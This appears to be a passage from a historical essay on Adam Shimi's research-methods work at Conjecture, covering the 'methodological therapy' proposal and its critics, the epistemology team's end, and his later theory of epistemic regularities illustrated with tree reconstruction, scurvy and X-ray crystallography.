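
1. What is the researcher trying to accomplish? They want to know whether the conjecture is solid enough to spend another year on. Certifying a finished AI as safe would be a different aim and would need stronger evidence.
2. What cached methodology are they following? They treat "unproved" as if it meant "unknown". As a result, they have not looked for counterexamples in small cases or asked what else would have to be true if the conjecture were.
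3. How did scientists and inventors of the past achieve the same aim, and what other methods did they use? Cryptographers, for example, built widely used systems on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, after many people had looked for a fast method and failed.
4. Which methodologies appear in the history of science and technology, what did they make possible, and how did they fail? Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before Cauchy and Weierstrass gave it rigorous foundations, so insisting on proof first would have cost them a great deal. But weaker evidence has misled people too. One standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often.
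5. What purpose does the cached methodology serve? A proof rules out rare exceptions. These matter more in alignment than in most fields, because a strong optimizer may find the one case in a billion where the conjecture fails.
6. What could go wrong if someone exposes or replaces the habit? The researcher could build a year's work on a false conjecture, or lose the care that made their results worth reading.

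A sensible outcome would be for the researcher to keep demanding proof of anything the safety of a working AI depends on, and to use evidence that is easier to get when choosing which conjectures to try to prove. Someone who stopped after the third question might have told the researcher to give up on proof.

### Four examples from the history of science

Shimi claimed that none of the four demanding activities is strictly necessary, and supported this with a one-sentence historical example for each.

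Shimi wrote that Einstein worked out special and general relativity without new experiments, using the known laws of physics as a compressed record of earlier data. That is largely right. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity starts from familiar facts about magnets and conductors, and mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. For general relativity, he relied on the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. He checked the finished theory against a known anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. A theorist can therefore work without new experiments if there are enough earlier results to use, but alignment researchers in 2022 had no comparable body of laws. Shimi also quoted a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that nobody should think working without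 new experiments is easy, because experiments have often contradicted armchair reasoning.

Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831 with hardly any algebra. He did careful experiments and pictured lines of force, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. This is a strong example of discovery without formalism, but formalism was still needed. James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's lines into equations and calculated from them that electromagnetic waves would travel at the speed of light. Faraday could not have calculated that speed from his pictures. Maxwell also considered Faraday's way of thinking mathematical, only without the usual symbols.

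The temperature scale is the weakest of the four examples. The International Temperature Scale of 1990, which laboratories use to calibrate thermometers, assigns exact temperatures to fixed points such as the freezing point of zinc. It prescribes different instruments for different ranges and interpolates between the fixed points with long polynomials, one of them of the fifteenth degree. Shimi presented the scale as a way of grounding thermometers without unification. But its designers chose its values to match, as closely as they could, thermodynamic temperature, a single quantity that Lord Kelvin had defined in the nineteenth century. Henri Victor Regnault would have been a better example. In the 1840s he judged types of thermometer by whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another, which required no theory of heat.

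Shimi's last example was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most complexity theorists believe it, although it has no accepted proof. Part of their evidence comes from algorithms that look for approximate solutions. One example involves logical formulas made of many clauses with three different variables each, such as "A or B or not C". Random guesses break each clause one time in eight, so they satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average, and a fast algorithm can guarantee that fraction. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast algorithm could guarantee any larger fixed fraction, even if only for formulas that can be satisfied completely, then P would equal NP. Algorithm designers have reached many such limits without crossing one, which would be an odd coincidence if P equalled NP. Complexity theorists therefore have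 good evidence for the conjecture without a proof of it, but that evidence relies on many other proofs, including Håstad's.

Proofs have become much easier to produce since then. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Some experiments have also become cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an AI agent that devises and tests training methods at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Researchers now have less reason to look for ways around proofs and experiments, which were both on the 2022 list, and more of the difficulty lies in formalising and unifying ideas and in choosing what to test or prove.

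### Some of the steps or all of them

Linda Linsefors, one of the Refine participants, objected in the comments that all of Shimi's examples used at least one of the four activities, so the examples could just as well be evidence that the list is important. She also argued that some physicists specialise in theory and leave experiments to others, but this division of labour doesn't mean that physics doesn't need experiments. The histories of Einstein and Faraday support this second point.

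Shimi replied that he only wanted to challenge the belief that doing science *always* requires a given activity, since sometimes there is a shortcut or the problem is at a different stage. Linsefors agreed, but said it was obvious that researchers don't need every activity every time. If people did need to be told this, she said, a lot of science must consist of going through the motions, and she wondered why smart and curious people would work like that.

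Her own answer came from her PhD in physics. She had used the method her supervisor gave her while trying to understand the reasons for it, but spent less time on the field's assumptions than she wanted because she had to keep publishing. She concluded that good research habits depend on not having competing incentives. This is a harder objection than her first, because a therapist could have told her little that she didn't know. She already knew that she was working on assumptions she hadn't examined, but she lacked the time to examine them.

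Another commenter liked the project but doubted that swapping one method for another would often be a pure gain, because the rest of a researcher's work will have adapted to the old method. For the researcher with the conjecture, the demand for proof may also have shaped which problems they choose and whom they work with. The commenter therefore expected some friction at first and did not consider it a bad sign, but suggested trying to predict side effects. Shimi agreed that replacing a method outright would be premature. The team would begin by showing researchers their cached methods and making alternatives from history seem credible.

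The commenter also suggested experimenting on newcomers, since less research would be lost if the therapy failed. Shimi preferred established researchers, partly because the team could compare their work with what they had done before to judge whether it was helping. This is an advantage, but conceptual research produces few clear results in a year, and comparing a handful of people with their earlier selves would reveal only a large effect. Another suggestion was to interview people outside alignment who manage without a method that alignment researchers rely on. Shimi had not thought of this and said he would look out for opportunities, but he expected to learn more from history, where one can see in hindsight whether a method worked.

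### Would it help in time?

A full theory of research methods could easily take longer than Conjecture's 5 to 15 years. The team answered that its work was robust to scaling down, a phrase the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant had used for an alignment plan that still works if the AI is less than perfect. In Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (July 2022), Shimi used the idea to test any claim that solving one subproblem would be enough, by asking whether the claim still holds if people solve the subproblem only partly. The claim that interpretability is enough, for instance, fails this test. Complete interpretability might let developers catch every dangerous plan an AI forms, but merely good interpretability might miss a crucial one.

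Shimi thought methodological therapy passed. He argued that answering even one or two of the six questions would probably help, because researchers who understand their aims and habits can adapt more easily. He added that big advances in science often follow from small changes in method, but gave no examples. Which questions the team answers also matters. Shimi's own warning about bad therapy implies that a researcher who learns of a habit and its alternatives, but not the habit's purpose, could end up worse off.

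The team planned to try the process on Conjecture's interpretability team and the Refine participants, then extend it to other researchers, field-builders and newcomers. It does not appear to have published any results, and Shimi did not mention the therapy in *What I Learned Running Refine* two months later. That autumn, the interpretability researchers replaced long, deep projects with much faster cycles of trying something and adjusting. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that they learned more in two months than in the previous six. Conjecture did not credit the epistemology team with the change.

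## The end of the team and Shimi's later theory of methods (November 2022 to 2026)

On 23 November 2022, Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour and Chris Scammell published a review of Conjecture's first eight months. They expected AI to become dangerous soon, so they thought alignment research had to advance much faster than traditional science. They wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works". They wrote that, by that standard, most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

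### Conjecture's verdict

The four gave the epistemology team full credit for taking on questions that few others were studying, and said its work had clarified the company's strategy. But they also said that "comparison is irrelevant", and that the work so far had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". They were equally critical of Conjecture's other research. They said the new basic unit that the interpretability team had proposed for describing neural networks had negligible practical use.

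They measured progress in interpretability by "affordances", the concrete things researchers can do after a breakthrough that they couldn't do before. The epistemology team would have done badly on this test too. Its essays might change how people think about alignment, but gave researchers few new things to do. Methodological therapy was meant to change what researchers do, but the proposal was only two months old.

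Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, commented that alignment had always been a "long slow slog" and that people who made real progress had stared at the problem for long periods. If so, eight months was too short to judge any theoretical work, especially that of a team whose success would show up mainly in other people's research. Conjecture's leaders could answer that they didn't have longer. Their verdict is therefore better evidence that the work had not paid off quickly than that it was wrong.

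Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, was more impressed with Conjecture than he had expected, and placed its performance at about the 88th percentile of his forecast. But he praised a series of posts on language models and a policy on handling dangerous information. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed that Conjecture had not yet addressed the "hard core of alignment". Another reader asked for examples of work that had. If there were few or none, falling short of that standard would not be a particular reason to criticize the epistemology team.

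Conjecture's leaders still believed that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but they decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda because they had limited money. Shimi had left resources out of his case for pluralism. Epistemology was still supposed to be part of the new agenda, along with interpretability, tools for researchers and the study of language models.

A day later, in *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi called his team's work "far more fundamental and neglected than field-building". He was deciding how to spend his time, while his colleagues were assessing results, so this doesn't contradict their verdict. But they had just refused to count neglect in the work's favour. A neglected question may still have easy discoveries left in it, or other people may have considered it and found nothing to work on.

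### How the team ended

Conjecture does not appear to have announced the end of the team. In the LessWrong index *Conjecture (org)*, the last post under Shimi's name is his account of Refine. The index lists some posts, including *Methodological Therapy*, without authors, so he may have co-written later ones.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) set out the company's new main research direction, which was to build AI from understandable steps of human-like reasoning so that developers could predict and limit what it can do. This fits the epistemology team's earlier work, because it is an attempt to enforce boundedness, one of Shimi's six assumptions. Leahy later dated the first ideas for it to the late summer of 2022, when the team was publishing a lot. But the proposal credits similar ideas to other people and organisations and doesn't mention the team, so any influence is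 a guess. It does list progress in epistemology among what the finished systems could speed up.

In June 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* said that the research agenda that included epistemology had run from March to November 2022, and that Shimi was "now pursuing different projects". The remark about Shimi comes in a passage about Refine, so it may mean only that he had moved on from the incubator. By February 2024 Leahy was describing Conjecture as "all in" on cognitive emulation. He named interpretability and several other approaches the company had tried, but did not mention epistemology. The team had probably ended by then, perhaps up to a year earlier.

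In 2024 Shimi was working with Conjecture's leaders, either again or still. That year he, Leahy, Alfour and two others published *The Compendium*, a long argument about the race to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and about how to avoid a catastrophe. Three of his four co-authors had written the November 2022 review. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that *The Compendium* was "very much a team project" and that he had probably not contributed the most.

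Shimi also answered readers' comments on *The Compendium*. Several readers, more often technical ones, had found part of the argument too thin, and he said the authors were improving it. He defended the prologue's adversarial tone as deliberate, but was waiting to see whether it put people off. *The Compendium* is about the danger of the race and what to do about it, rather than research methods.

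### From epistemology to methods

Shimi continued that study on a blog, which he renamed For Methods in answer to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975). He explained that he had thought his subject was epistemology, but had realised that he wanted to understand methods themselves, and he now saw epistemology as just one way of explaining them. He also widened his scope to any activity in which people reliably do difficult things, including cooking, sport and animation.

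In *A Methodologist's Apology*, Shimi asks how methods work, why people still fail at some problems, and why methods that succeed in one field fail in another. He now treats alignment, which in his view had made "next to no progress in ten years", as one of several examples of failure, along with nutrition. Unlike his 2022 effort to speed up alignment research before a deadline, the later project has no deadline, and he doesn't work on it full-time.

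Feyerabend argued from the history of science that no fixed method fits everything scientists have done, and that the only principle one can defend in all circumstances is "anything goes". Shimi accepts the history and agrees that the simple logical models of twentieth-century philosophy leave out most of what scientists do. But he doesn't think it follows that methods have nothing general in common. Similarly, doctors use different drugs for different diseases, but pharmacologists can still explain in general terms how drugs work.

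Feyerabend may not have held the view that Shimi rejects, that scientists should use any method they like. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, quoted in *Anything goes*, reads the phrase "anything goes" as the reaction of someone who believes in a single scientific method and then sees how scientists actually work. If Kidd is right, Feyerabend and Shimi would disagree mainly about whether anyone can explain which methods suit which problems.

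Shimi found the beginnings of an explanation in Mark Wilson's *Physics Avoidance* (2017), a book on language and science that draws heavily on the study of materials. Wilson asks how people with small brains and few words manage to solve even basic problems in physics. For example, predicting how far a steel beam will sag means, in principle, following every atom in it, about 10²⁷ in a 100-kilogram beam. Engineers instead use the beam's dimensions and supports, the load, and a number for the stiffness of steel. This works because steel under a moderate load sags in proportion to the load and springs back afterwards. Under a heavy enough load it bends permanently, and the same calculation gives the wrong answer.

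Wilson calls this kind of shortcut "physics avoidance" and the circumstances that allow it "descriptive opportunities". Shimi's term is "epistemic regularity", a property of a system that lets a method take a shortcut and still work. In one of his examples, cooks can guess amounts because most dishes still turn out well, but bakers have to weigh their ingredients.

He uses regularities to answer his three questions. Methods work when they exploit a regularity, and problems stay open when they lack regularities that people know how to exploit. A method fails to transfer when the new field lacks the regularity it relied on. *Methodological Therapy* lacked this account. The account also covers the six assumptions in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which are regularities that other fields have and alignment may not. The philosophical article *Method Pluralism, Method Mismatch, & Method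 Bias* starts from the similar observation that scientists choose methods to suit their situation and can therefore choose badly.

### Family trees of species, languages and manuscripts

Shimi's most detailed comparison is in *Variations on tree reconstruction*. Biologists reconstruct family trees for species, linguists for languages, and textual critics for manuscripts. Shimi thinks they all rely on what he calls the Genealogical Regularity, which is roughly that things descended from a common ancestor with occasional changes keep traces of their descent.

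Suppose two of the three surviving copies of a text lack the same line. Either both scribes copied a manuscript that already lacked it, or each skipped it independently. If a scribe skips a given line one time in a thousand, the shared gap is about a thousand times more likely if the two copies share a parent that the third lacks than if they don't. But if half of all scribes would modernise a certain old spelling, a shared modern spelling is only about 2.5 times more likely with such a parent. The method therefore depends on scribes rarely making the same change independently. Where that holds, textual critics can work back to the archetype, the manuscript from which all the surviving ones descend.

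Biologists get good results from powerful statistical versions of the method. Textual critics, and to some extent linguists, have had less success with them. Shimi attributes the difference to how often similarities in each field arise other than by inheritance, such as when separate lineages develop the same feature independently. Languages also borrow from each other. English took much of its vocabulary from French, so a program that only counted shared words would place it too close to French, although its nearest relatives include Dutch and German.

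Specialists were already arguing about this in their own terms. In *Save the Trees*, Jacques and List describe a long tradition of scepticism about family trees in linguistics, defend the trees, and discuss when linguists should apply them. *Cladistic Parsimony, Historical Linguistics, and Cultural Phylogenetics* responds to two common objections to using biologists' methods on culture: that borrowing spoils the tree, and that culture changes by a different mechanism from species. In both cases, the objection is that a regularity is missing. Shimi's theory makes it easier to compare such arguments across fields, but here it did not uncover a problem the specialists had missed.

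A reader also corrected one of Shimi's comparisons. Textual critics often judge the more difficult of two readings to be the older, because scribes tend to replace hard words with easy ones. Shimi knew of nothing like this in the study of species, but the reader replied that biologists understand the idea very well and build it into standard models, which give different genetic changes different probabilities. Anyone who compares this many fields will make some mistakes like this and needs specialists to catch them.

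Grouping methods together can also mislead. *Loose Talk Kills* describes the danger of "inference by pun", in which people establish a claim with one set of methods and then draw conclusions from a similar-sounding claim that needs different tests. The word "inheritance" could lead to this mistake here, because children get their genes from their parents but learn words from neighbours and schoolmates as well.

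### Spotting a regularity before the method works

If the only evidence for a regularity is that a method worked, citing the regularity doesn't explain why the method worked. The theory needs cases where people can identify the regularity in some other way, preferably in advance.

Shimi uses scurvy as an example of a cure that was found long before its explanation. He takes the case from the programmer Jimmy Koppel, who calls advice that works for reasons nobody understands "citrus advice". In the eighteenth century James Lind showed by experiment that citrus fruit cures scurvy, and the Royal Navy began giving its sailors lemon juice. In the nineteenth century people switched to limes, and men on polar voyages were getting scurvy as late as 1910. The full advice was to use lemons, not limes, and never to boil the juice or store it in copper. This advice works because the body needs vitamin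 C, which limes contain less of and which heat and copper destroy. Scientists isolated the vitamin only in about 1932, well over a century after the navy began using the cure. Doctors could then predict which foods would prevent scurvy without testing them at sea.

In X-ray crystallography, people found the regularity first. Physicists developed the technique in the 1910s on simple substances such as salt. It uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to work out where the atoms are, which requires the atoms to repeat in a regular pattern. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot got a sharp X-ray pattern from crystals of the protein pepsin, which showed that protein molecules could repeat regularly enough for the technique to work. John Kendrew's group published the first protein structure in 1958, after 24 more years of hard work. The case is also an exception to Shimi's remark that physicists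 almost always fail at complex problems outside their own discipline.

The crystallographers could check for the regularity because they understood why their method worked on salt, whereas nobody knew why lemons worked. A theory of regularities can therefore help people decide whether to borrow a method they already understand, but it helps much less in finding a new one. Shimi hopes the theory will eventually let people design a suitable method for any new situation, but he admits he is "far from a full theory of regularities" that could explain why any given method works or fails. For now he is collecting more cases.

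In alignment, the theory could already be somewhat useful for checking existing methods. For example, developers often train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving raters hard questions whose answers the researchers already know. If the raters do badly, developers have a reason to distrust the method on such questions before they rely on it. They would still have to find another method, which would require a regularity that nobody has yet identified.
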